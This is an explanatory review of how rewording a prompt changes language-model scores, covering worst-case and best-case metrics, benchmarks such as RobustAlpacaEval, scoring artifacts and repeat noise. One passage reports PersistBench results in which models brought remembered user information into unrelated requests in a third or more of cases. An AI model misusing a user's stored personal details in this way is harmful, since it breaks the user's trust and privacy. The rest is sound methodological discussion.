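# Worst-prompt performance of language models and the difficulty of predicting it

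## What does "worst prompt" mean, and how is it measured?

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. The prompt may be a single question, a document with a question at the end, or a page of standing instructions followed by a customer's complaint. People can phrase almost any request in many ways without changing its meaning, yet one phrasing can get a good answer and another a poor one. Researchers who study the worst prompt want to know how badly a model does on the least favourable phrasing of a request, and whether anyone could have identified that phrasing beforehand.

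*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines worst prompt performance as the lowest performance a model shows across paraphrases of one query that match in meaning and fluency. A "wording" is one particular phrasing of a request, and two wordings are equivalent if a competent reader would take them to ask for the same thing.

### Equivalent wordings

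Equivalence is easy to define, but checking it takes a lot of work. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, and people then reviewed and corrected every one. In *State of What Art?*, a study of how reworded instructions affect 20 models, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had an annotator check paraphrases written by GPT-3.5. The annotator found about 90% of them sound for one set of tasks and about 84% for another.

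A failure rate of that size distorts a minimum more than an average. Suppose one paraphrase in ten asks for something slightly different, and a tester uses ten unchecked paraphrases of each request. If the faults are independent, the chance that a set contains at least one faulty paraphrase is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A faulty paraphrase is a strong candidate for the lowest score, so the "worst prompt" would often ask a different question from the original.

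Automatic similarity scores are a weak check on whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as highly similar. For their medical questions, they used three models that judge whether one text implies another, and kept a rewording only if at least two of the three found that it and the original implied each other. Of 2,000 candidate rewordings, 1,776 passed this filter, and 1,761 remained after two language models and a clinician reviewed them.

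*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) defines a meaning-preserving change more loosely, as one that leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing a reader needs to find it. This allows typos and run-together words, which the definition of Cao and colleagues would exclude because it requires fluent text. A "worst" figure from one study may therefore include damaged prompts that the other leaves out.

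### Instructions and requests

Most early work varied only the task-level instruction, a general instruction reused across many inputs. One template that Mizrahi and colleagues tested was an instruction to write a word that does not contain a certain letter, with software filling in a new letter each time. Replacing "contain" with "have" in that template lowered the accuracy of Falcon-7B, a small open model, from 81% to 19%.

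A case-level request is a single user request that contains both the instruction and the content. An example from Cao and colleagues asks the model to act as a customer service representative and help a customer who has been unable to sign in to a website for four days. Older benchmarks split requests like this into an instruction (act as a representative) and an input (the sign-in trouble), but real users seldom separate the two. The next request in the example asks for a story about a curious five-year-old who hates rules. The two requests have no shared instruction that a tester could reword once for both.

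### Scoring an answer

Comparing prompt wordings requires a score for each answer. The simplest scoring method is exact match, in which a program checks the model's output against the correct answer character by character. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which studies formatting choices such as colons and capital letters, uses a slightly looser version as one of its two measures. This version ignores differences in capitals and spacing and checks only whether the output begins with the expected answer. A model that replies "The answer is Paris" when the program expects "Paris" still gets no credit.

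A language model can be tested on multiple-choice questions without writing out an answer. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The tester ends the prompt with "Answer:", compares the probabilities of the option letters, and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. Alkaeed and colleagues score five options this way. The result involves no random draw, but it shows only which option the model favors at that point in the text, and the model might choose differently if it answered at length.

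A third method uses another language model to grade the response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the technique, includes a prompt that gives the judge model a reference answer and tells it to rate the response from 1 to 10. Judges can also mark a response as right or wrong, and they can recognize correct answers in unexpected forms.

The scoring method can change how sensitive a model appears to its prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's small open model Gemma-2 on science questions under twelve instruction templates. When the model was scored by the probabilities it gave the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model scored the written answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

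Open-ended requests such as the five-year-old's story have no correct answer to match, so the usual measure is the win rate, the estimated probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's. The standard example is AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people typed into an early chatbot demo. According to the *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, a judge model sees both models' answers to the same instruction in random order and picks the one it prefers. Identical answers earn half a win each. The current version replaces this yes-or-no preference with a graded one computed from the judge's token probabilities.

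Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write the measure as follows, where z_m is the tested model's answer to instruction x, z_b is the reference model's answer and f is the judge's estimated probability of preferring z_m:

`winrate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]`

A score of 50 means the judge rates the model's answer as equal to the reference. A score of 30 on one request means the judge would probably prefer the reference, but the model's answer may still be perfectly usable.

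Judge models also tend to favour longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues compared a GPT-4 model's answers with its own ordinary answers, its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. A wording can therefore look bad only because it draws a shorter reply. Their corrected measure, which estimates the preference at equal length, narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

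### Greedy decoding and random sampling

The text of an answer depends on both the model's next-token probabilities and the decoding rule used to choose tokens. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Random sampling draws each token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on this variation, explains how one different token can cascade into a different answer or, where the model controls software, a different action.

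Greedy decoding is attractive for comparing wordings because it removes the randomness of sampling. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write paraphrases and checks whether they cause factual errors, turns off sampling in the answering model so that any error must come from the paraphrase.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes, however, that greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer, because choosing the most probable token at one step can rule out a more probable sequence later. Greedy output is also not perfectly repeatable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran identical prompts with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of graphics chip, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 9 points at a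 common 16-bit precision. The variation vanished at 32-bit precision, because it had come from rounding errors that flipped the order of nearly tied tokens. Sampling and rounding both contribute to repeat noise, which is the variation in scores when the same model gets exactly the same wording again. A careless measurement counts that noise as an effect of wording.

### Two versions of the worst

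Let s(p, x) be the score, from 0 to 1, of the model's answer to question x under wording p, averaged over many repeats if the answers are random. Let E_x be the average over all questions in the test. The scores form a grid with a row for each wording and a column for each question, and "worst" can be defined on this grid in two ways.

| | Task-level | Case-level |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | `min over p of E_x[s(p, x)]` | `E_x[min over p of s(p, x)]` |
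| Best | `max over p of E_x[s(p, x)]` | `E_x[max over p of s(p, x)]` |
| Best–worst gap | best minus worst | best minus worst |

The task-level worst averages each row and takes the lowest result, which is the average score of the wording that does worst over the whole test set. The case-level worst takes the lowest score in each column and averages these scores. The plain average score is the mean of the whole grid, so it is the same whether rows or columns are averaged first.

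Sclar and colleagues use the task-level version and call the gap the "performance spread". Cao and colleagues use the case-level version. They have little choice, because each request in their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, has its own eleven wordings. The third wording of the sign-in request is unrelated to the third wording of the story request, so it would be meaningless to average the scores of the third wordings across requests.

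The case-level worst can never exceed the task-level worst. Pick any wording q. On every question x, the lowest score over all wordings is no higher than the score under q, because q is one of the wordings:

`min over p of s(p, x) ≤ s(q, x)`

Averaging both sides over the questions gives

`E_x[min over p of s(p, x)] ≤ E_x[s(q, x)]`

This inequality holds for every q, including the wording with the lowest average, for which the right-hand side is the task-level worst. The case-level worst is therefore never higher than the task-level worst, and the two are equal only if a single wording scores lowest, alone or tied, on every question. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the case-level best is at least as high as the task-level best, so the case-level gap is always at least as wide as the task-level gap.

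A grid of three wordings and three questions shows how much the two can differ. Each wording fails on a different question, and the grid marks a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Wording B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Wording C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Lowest on the question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
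| Highest on the question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every wording scores 67%, so the task-level worst and best are both 67% and the task-level gap is zero. A tester who looked only at the right-hand column would conclude that wording makes no difference. But the case-level worst is 0%, because the model gets every question wrong under at least one wording, and the case-level best is 100%.

If all three wordings in the grid instead fail on question 1 and succeed on the other two, each row still averages 67%, but the case-level worst and best are now 67% too, because the wording makes no difference to which questions the model gets right. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about multiple-choice tests that shuffle the answer options. An average of 0.5 may come from a model that always gets the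 same half of the questions right, or from one that has an even chance on each. The paper's "worst accuracy" is the case-level worst for right-or-wrong scoring, meaning the share of questions the model gets right in every version tested.

Romanou and colleagues summarise the same kind of grid by splitting the variance in right and wrong answers into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to answers to the same question changing between right and wrong. The second part accounts for all of the variance in the first grid above and none of it in the altered grid.

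The task-level and case-level worst also depend on which wordings are tested. Adding a wording can lower either figure but never raise it, and the case-level figure falls much faster. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering correctly under any wording, independently each time. If each wording is run once, the case-level worst is about 90% with one wording and 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, with eleven, even though no wording is worse than another. The task-level worst over a long test would stay close to 90%. Case-level figures from studies with different numbers of wordings are therefore not directly comparable.

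The task-level worst also takes fewer runs to find than the worst wording for a single user's request. Filling the whole grid takes one run per wording per question, and the number of possible versions grows quickly. A question with five answer options has 120 orderings. To find the task-level worst, Sclar and colleagues avoid most of these runs by testing formats on small batches of questions and using the remaining runs on the formats that look most extreme. This works because each format can be tested on many questions. A single request gives only one answer per wording, so the tester has to run every wording to find the lowest score.

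### Who needs which figure

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes one system prompt, an instruction that its software places ahead of every customer's message. It can try several versions on a set of test questions and keep the one that scores best. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the task-level best for this situation, with a fresh set of questions to confirm that the winning template's score was not luck. The task-level worst shows how low the score could be if the company skipped this testing. In the three-by-three grid, skipping it would make no difference, because A, B and C are equally good.

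Most methods of prompt improvement need a stock of questions with known answers, and Cao and colleagues object that a user who types one request once has only a single question with no answer yet. If that user asks question 2 in wording B, the answer is wrong, however well B does on average over other questions. The case-level worst gives a lower bound on how often such a user will get a correct answer, not a forecast. In the three-by-three grid, a user who picks a wording at random fails one time in three, as the plain average of 67% already predicts. The case-level worst of 0% adds that every question in the grid has at least one wording that produces a wrong answer.

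In many products, the company fixes the system prompt and the customer writes the rest in free text. Even if the company picks the system prompt with the best average score on its test questions, individual customers may still get poor answers because of how they word their questions.

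## How large is the gap between the best and the worst wording?

The most cited figures come from RobustAlpacaEval, which Cao and colleagues built from TinyAlpacaEval, a small subset of AlpacaEval. Each request comes in eleven wordings: the original and ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people corrected by hand. In one example they gave GPT-4, "I want you to act as a Tiktok Ads Keywords generator" becomes "Your role will be to serve as a TikTok Ads Keywords generator".

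Paraphrases of the same request differ a good deal in wording. The word-level edit distance between two paraphrases, meaning the number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, averaged 72% of their mean length.

Seven models answered every wording: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 (which the paper calls ChatGPT), three sizes of Meta's Llama-2-chat, two sizes of Google's Gemma 1.1, and Mistral-7B-instruct. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the reference model, so a win rate of 50 means a draw with it.

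| Model | Original wording | Worst | Best | Average | Gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.32 | 4.42 | 36.60 | 15.27 | 32.18 | 11.78 |
| ChatGPT | 17.46 | 5.44 | 39.88 | 19.96 | 34.44 | 12.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.56 | 4.22 | 45.26 | 21.82 | 41.04 | 14.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.61 | 5.42 | 43.54 | 19.52 | 38.12 | 13.32 |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.48 | 4.83 | 52.05 | 23.97 | 47.22 | 16.25 |
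| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.57 | 8.73 | 62.38 | 31.04 | 53.65 | 19.07 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.23 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 29.18 | 45.48 | 15.61 |

Other papers usually quote the last row, for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 29.18 on average, 54.86 with the best wording of each request, and 9.38 with the worst. Gemma-1.1-7B had a wider gap between best and worst, at nearly 54 points. Nobody could get either extreme in practice, because picking the best or worst wording for each request requires already knowing the scores.

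Which model looks best also depends on which score is compared. Llama-2-70B scores higher than Gemma-1.1-7B on the original and worst wordings, but lower on the best wordings and on average. The worst scores of the other five models all lie between 4.2 and 5.5, too close to rank, and Cao and colleagues give no error bars.

For example, one request asks whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" is spam. Given the original wording, Llama-2-7B-chat replied that it probably was, and scored 0.9922 out of 1. A paraphrase asked the model to examine the "email topic" and decide whether to categorize the email as spam. The model replied that the email did not appear to be spam, citing its good grammar and supposed personal touch, and scored 0.0005. "Topic" is a slightly odd substitute for "subject", but few readers would think the paraphrase asked for something else.

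All seven models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are now obsolete, so the table does not show how large the gap is for current models. Testing more wordings would have lowered the worst scores, and an unknown part of each gap comes from random variation between runs of the same wording.

### One instruction for a whole test set

Earlier studies measured the task-level gap. The largest, by Mizrahi and colleagues, covers 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million answers. After checking the wordings, they had an average of 240 per task for ten simple language exercises, such as finding a rhyme, and 175 for fifteen harder reasoning tasks. They ran each wording on 100 questions.

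The study mainly tested whether the choice of wording changes which model performs best. It used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording ranks the models in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 for the simple language exercises and from 0.63 to 0.87 for the reasoning tasks. A separate test found significant differences between wordings in 21 of these 25 tasks. On the other fourteen tasks, for which people wrote the alternative instructions, the same test gave a p-value below 0.05 for seven. In a smaller trial with four OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best on one wording of a homophone task and the worst on another.

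Sclar and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied only the layout, including whether the options were labeled with letters or Roman numerals. They drew ten layouts at random for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread between the best and the worst layout was 7.5 accuracy points. The 76-point spread that later papers repeat is the maximum, from one task on LLaMA-2-13B. They also tested GPT-3.5 on 320 layouts and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

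The 7.5-point spread is probably the better guide to what a developer would have seen in 2023. It understates the full range because it covers only ten of the many possible prompt layouts. For about a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not eliminate the spread.

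The newest large task-level measurement is *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), an audit of 15 small open-weight models. It measures spread on the ten instruction-tuned models, which have 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 500 questions from each of five benchmarks under five versions of the prompt, with greedy decoding. One version is a plain instruction. The others move the instruction, add three solved examples, ask for a different output format, or drop the instruction and end with "The answer is:".

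The table gives the difference between best and worst accuracy in percentage points. It leaves out the changed-format version, as Karmakar and Chatterjee did, because of a scoring fault described below.

| Benchmark | Smallest spread | Median of ten models | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 2.8 | 28.3 | 91.6 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.8 | 18.9 | 53.8 |
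| AG News (what is a news item about?) | 23.6 | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, usually four options) | 4.6 | 9.8 | 56.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions, up to ten options) | 1.4 | 10.8 | 26.0 |

These spreads are mostly wider than the 7.5 points that Sclar and colleagues found, but not all of the difference comes from wording. Adding three solved examples gives a model more information and dropping the instruction gives it less, so the four versions are not all equivalent. The spreads on MMLU-Pro are small because the five models that Karmakar and Chatterjee studied most closely got only 16% to 29% of the questions right, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

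A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the largest spread on every benchmark. Models of this type tend to write out their thinking before they answer. The audit limited replies to 32 tokens, so some of the 91.6-point spread may come from replies that were cut off. Without that model, the widest spread on SST-2 is 50 points, for Mistral-7B.

### Outputs that a program cannot read

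A change of wording can also lower a model's score without changing its answer, if the scoring program can no longer find the answer. On ARC-Challenge, the changed-format prompt told the model to think step by step and give its letter on the last line, but the scoring program looked for the letter at the start. Average accuracy for five models fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, and all five scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

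Karmakar and Chatterjee then rescored the same replies in two ways. A program that searched each whole reply for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought accuracy back to 75.5%. Appending "Final answer:" to each reply and letting the model add one letter brought it to 80.8%. The models had been answering about as well as before, and the original scorer had caused nearly all of the collapse.

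Their other example is harder to attribute to the scorer. After each answer, they used the same wording to ask the model for its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. When the preceding question used the plain-instruction version, Mistral-7B almost never replied with a number that their program could read. It did so 0.2% of the time on SST-2, 0.6% on AG News and 4.6% on MNLI. Under the other three versions included in the spread, it passed the audit's threshold of 80% readable replies in 12 of 15 combinations of version and benchmark. An average over all versions would have shown a rate of 60% to 70% and hidden the failure.

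A system that relies on the model's confidence figure would get no usable figure under one version of its prompt, even if the answers were just as good. This may matter more than a few points of accuracy to a company that sends doubtful answers to a person.

### The same question, right and wrong

Task-level figures can hide changes on individual questions, as the three-by-three grid showed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both task-level and question-level changes on the same data. They used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and kept the rest only if a judge model and an entailment model both classified the meaning as unchanged. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases.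 Thirteen models answered the questions with greedy decoding.

For most models and benchmarks, average accuracy across all wordings was within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. But the same model gave conflicting results on up to 47.6% of questions. The figures for GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, average over wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
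|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

The case-level gap can be no larger than the figure in the last column. A question adds to the gap only if the model gets it right under one wording and fails under another, and every such question has conflicting results. GPT-4.1's case-level gap was therefore at most about 8 points on MATH-500 and 30 on SimpleQA. The gap can be smaller than this limit, because results also conflict when the model answers wrongly under one wording and declines to answer under another. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, got 0.0% of SimpleQA right but still had conflicting results on 8.2% of the questions.

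That is well below the 45 points for Llama-2-70B, but a win rate can vary widely between two acceptable replies, whereas a right-or-wrong score changes only when the answer changes.

For some models, the share of questions answered correctly under at least one wording was about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wording. Faghih and colleagues interpret this gap as knowledge that the model has but does not reliably retrieve. I would discount that interpretation somewhat, because a lucky guess under any one wording also counts as knowledge.

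### Does size bring steadiness?

Cao and colleagues concluded that scaling up a model improves its answers without making it more robust. Llama-2-chat's average win rate rose from 19.52 at 7 billion parameters to 23.97 at 13 billion and 29.18 at 70 billion, while the standard deviation across wordings rose from 13.32 to 16.25, then fell to 15.61. Gemma showed the same pattern.

The conclusion holds when the gap is measured in points, but it partly depends on that scale. The worst scores fall between 4 and 10 for models of every size, so a model with a higher best score almost automatically has a wider gap. As a share of the average score, the standard deviation fell from 0.68 for the smallest Llama model to 0.53 for the largest, and from 0.77 to 0.61 for Gemma.

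Karmakar and Chatterjee also found no dependable link between model size and spread. Across their five benchmarks, the rank correlation ranged from −0.24 to +0.47 and never differed reliably from zero. On SST-2, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) had a spread of 8.4 points, while Mistral-7B, almost twice its size, had a spread of 50.0. They tested only ten models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, so their results don't establish whether the same is true of models a hundred times larger.

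Faghih and colleagues got the opposite result with six sizes of Qwen3. On GSM8K, the share of questions with conflicting results fell steadily from 47.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 16.5% at 32 billion, while accuracy on the original wording rose from 62.7% to 94.2%. Across their thirteen models, the gap was widest for models of middling accuracy and narrower for the strongest. The studies may disagree because a model that gets nearly every question right can have few with conflicting results, whereas the models in RobustAlpacaEval all scored far below their reference, so their gap still had room to grow.

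*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot attempt a task and score its progress. Larger models in the same family tended to be more sensitive to the wording of the robot's instruction. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent across wordings, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent.

### Models of 2026

The newest models with published scores for each wording are in *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), a creativity test from November 2026. *AlienBench* asked ten models to describe a creature from an alien planet. Three judge models then counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and means of movement, differed from those of Earth animals. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen scored the basic prompt and five rewordings to check the effect of phrasing. The five proprietary models had these lowest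 and highest averages, out of 10.

| Model | Lowest wording | Highest wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.80 | 6.57 | 2.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.13 | 5.07 | 2.94 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.80 | 3.43 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 5.40 | 2.20 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 7.80 | 3.24 |

Noise accounts for some of this gap. Each model answered each rewording only ten times, and Claude Opus 5.5's scores on the basic prompt had a standard deviation of 1.5. If its scores vary as much under every wording, chance alone would typically produce a gap of a little more than a point between the highest and lowest of six ten-answer averages. The observed gap is more than twice that.

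The larger worry is that the wordings may not be equivalent. Eight of the ten models scored highest on the version that asks for "an organism" on "a planet other than Earth". An organism can be a plant or a microbe, while a reader may well take "creature" to mean an animal, so the "organism" version arguably invites stranger answers. The score also measures novelty, and a user might be just as happy with a less novel answer, such as a six-legged grazer.

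Two other checks published in 2026 found that rewording changed little, though neither looked for a worst case. The first, *PersistBench* (2026), tests how models misuse what they remember about a user. It compared 50 prompts with one rewording of each, using models from 2025. Claude 4.5 Sonnet brought a memory into an unrelated matter in 36% of the originals and 34% of the rewordings, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 68% and 76%. The change for Gemini is four answers out of 50.

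*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is the more careful check. Its benchmark has 285 prompts in which a model must choose whether to attend first to a person or animal at little risk or to an object about to be damaged. In a typical prompt, a dog in a raincoat and an unframed watercolour are both out in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, and two judge models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning or constraints or read badly, which left 262 prompts. Four models answered each version four times.

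| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Same, reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 (−6.30 to +0.28) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | +2.10 (−4.82 to +9.06) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 (−5.64 to +3.78) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 (−22.27 to +9.78) |

Every interval includes zero, as do those for a second measure, the share of prompts on which a model chose the person or animal at least once in four tries. Li and colleagues report no reliable shift, but add that this does not rule out an effect of arbitrary rewording. The interval for Jev includes a fall of 22 points. Many individual prompts could also flip in opposite directions and leave the average shift near zero, as Faghih and colleagues found behind their own stable averages. The check records which option a model prefers, and neither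 option is marked as correct.

No published study appears to give case-level best and worst scores for current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on ordinary open-ended requests with many checked wordings, the setting where the original claim was strongest. The literature review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still illustrates the problem with the 45.48-point gap for Llama-2-70B and the 76-point gap for LLaMA-2-13B.

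Cao and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could run RobustAlpacaEval on a current model. The old set-up would probably not be very informative, though, because a current model would beat the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, under almost any wording, and its scores would cluster near 100. A useful repeat would need a stronger reference model and several answers to each wording.

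## How much of the gap is caused by the wording itself?

Chance in the scores produces a best–worst gap even when all the wordings are equally good. In the earlier example, eleven such wordings were each run once. If the model's true success rate is 80% under every wording, the case-level worst is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, and the case-level best is almost 100%. The tester would report a gap of about 91 points, although the wording makes no difference.

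More runs shrink this false gap, but slowly. With 20 runs per wording, the measured success rates scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20), or about 9 points. The lowest of eleven such rates is, on average, about 15 points below the true 80%.

| Runs per wording | Expected worst | Expected best | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 100% | 91 points |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
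| 20 | 65% | 93% | 28 points |
| 100 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |

Task-level figures are affected much less. If the tester ran each of the eleven wordings once on 500 questions of this kind, the lowest average would be about 77% and the highest about 83%.

### Do eleven wordings reach the floor?

Cao and colleagues wanted to find out how many wordings a test needs. For every possible subset of each request's eleven wordings, they recorded Llama-2-70B-chat's lowest and highest scores, then averaged the results by subset size.

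| Number of wordings | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 16.33 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 | 24.49 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 | 33.60 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 | 40.99 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 54.11 | 44.18 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 45.48 |

They stopped at ten paraphrases because, they say, the scores "converge quickly". The steps do get smaller, but the worst score is still falling at the end. Going from five wordings to ten lowered it by 4.0 points, and the eleventh wording lowered it by another 0.55, more than a twentieth of what was left. From five wordings onward, adding one more to a set of n lowers the worst score by about 5.4/n points, which is a logarithmic decline with no lower limit. A win rate cannot go below zero, so the curve must flatten somewhere, but eleven wordings are too few to tell where. If the decline continued at the same pace, 22 wordings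 would give a worst score of about 5.5.

Repeat noise alone would produce a table of the same shape, so the table can't separate noise from wording. The size of the gap doesn't help much either. The 45.48-point gap is 2.9 times the model's standard deviation across wordings (15.61), and eleven draws from a normal distribution span about 3.2 standard deviations on average. Ordinary scatter is therefore enough to explain the gap, without any unusually bad wording.

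The answer depends on how much of the scatter would recur on a second run, and nobody has published that figure for RobustAlpacaEval. The gap caused by wording is roughly proportional to the square root of the share of variance that recurs. If half of the variance recurs, wording alone accounts for a gap of about 32 points, and if only a tenth does, about 14.

Cao and colleagues do not state whether their models sampled their answers or decoded greedily, and they describe no repeat runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) cites the study among those that run a model once per prompt and treat the output as the model's behaviour under that prompt. In their paper's checklist, Cao and colleagues explain that they left out error bars because the benchmark is meant to assess worst-prompt performance,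 which they say makes error bars less pertinent. The calculation above suggests that error bars are more pertinent in this case, since noise shifts a minimum but leaves an average roughly unchanged.

Greedy decoding would remove the sampling noise, but it wouldn't settle how much of the gap the wording causes. A model that gets a question right 80% of the time when sampled has several plausible answers close together. Greedy decoding gives one fixed answer to each wording, and a trivial rephrasing may change that answer. Eleven wordings then behave much like eleven random draws, and the worst can score just as low. The wording technically causes each change in the answer, but an extra comma or a different graphics chip might have caused it too, and a user would learn nothing general from knowing which wording failed.

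### Steady averages, flipped answers

Faulty scoring can also widen a gap when the answers are equally good. Hua and colleagues tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from this. They ran four small open models and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they used twelve templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased. All the models used greedy decoding.

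The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's variation across templates almost vanished once a judge model marked the answers. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that simplified each expression before comparing it with the correct answer gave scores about as stable as the judge's. The instability therefore came from crude matching rules, and a well-built program can avoid it.

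Hua and colleagues report that Gemma-2's judged accuracy has a range of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.005. These figures are inconsistent, because twelve values that span 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. Scoring with a second judge model gave almost the same standard deviation, so the range is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.017.

They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. That is a fair reading of task-level studies that relied on option probabilities or rigid matching, but it does not explain the gaps in RobustAlpacaEval, where a judge model already compared whole replies. Their own human check also gives a different result for individual questions.

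For each benchmark, they drew 50 questions, collected one model's answers to each question under all twelve templates, and had people mark the 600 answers as right or wrong. They then counted the questions whose twelve answers all got the same mark.

| Benchmark | Model | Same mark under all 12 templates | Case-level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 14 points |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 20 points |
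| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 48 points |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 34 points |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 32 points |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 12 points |
| All six | | 73% | 27 points |

The last column follows from the one before it because, when answers are marked only right or wrong, the case-level gap equals the share of questions with mixed marks.

Hua and colleagues read the 73% as strong evidence that templates hardly matter. That holds for the average over a test set, but on GPQA-Diamond nearly half the questions got a right answer with some templates and a wrong answer with others. Changing the template corrected some answers and spoiled others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

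The check cannot show how many of those questions are sensitive to wording. With 50 questions per benchmark, each figure could easily be off by ten points. Slight random variation on every question could also explain the result. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of departing from the model's usual result, only 73% of questions would get the same mark on all twelve templates. To distinguish a few wording-sensitive questions from slight random variation on all of them, a tester has to rerun identical prompts.

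### Running the same words again

When each wording gets n runs, the variance between the measured averages has two parts:

`variance between measured averages = variance due to wording + (variance between repeats) / n`

Romanou and colleagues describe how to split variation into question difficulty, wording and repeat noise, but they ran each version of a question only once. They note that any remaining run-to-run variation, particularly in models reached over the internet, therefore counts as sensitivity to the prompt. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests collecting 20 to 30 responses for most wordings, and fewer than five for only a few, before relying on such a split without further statistical correction.

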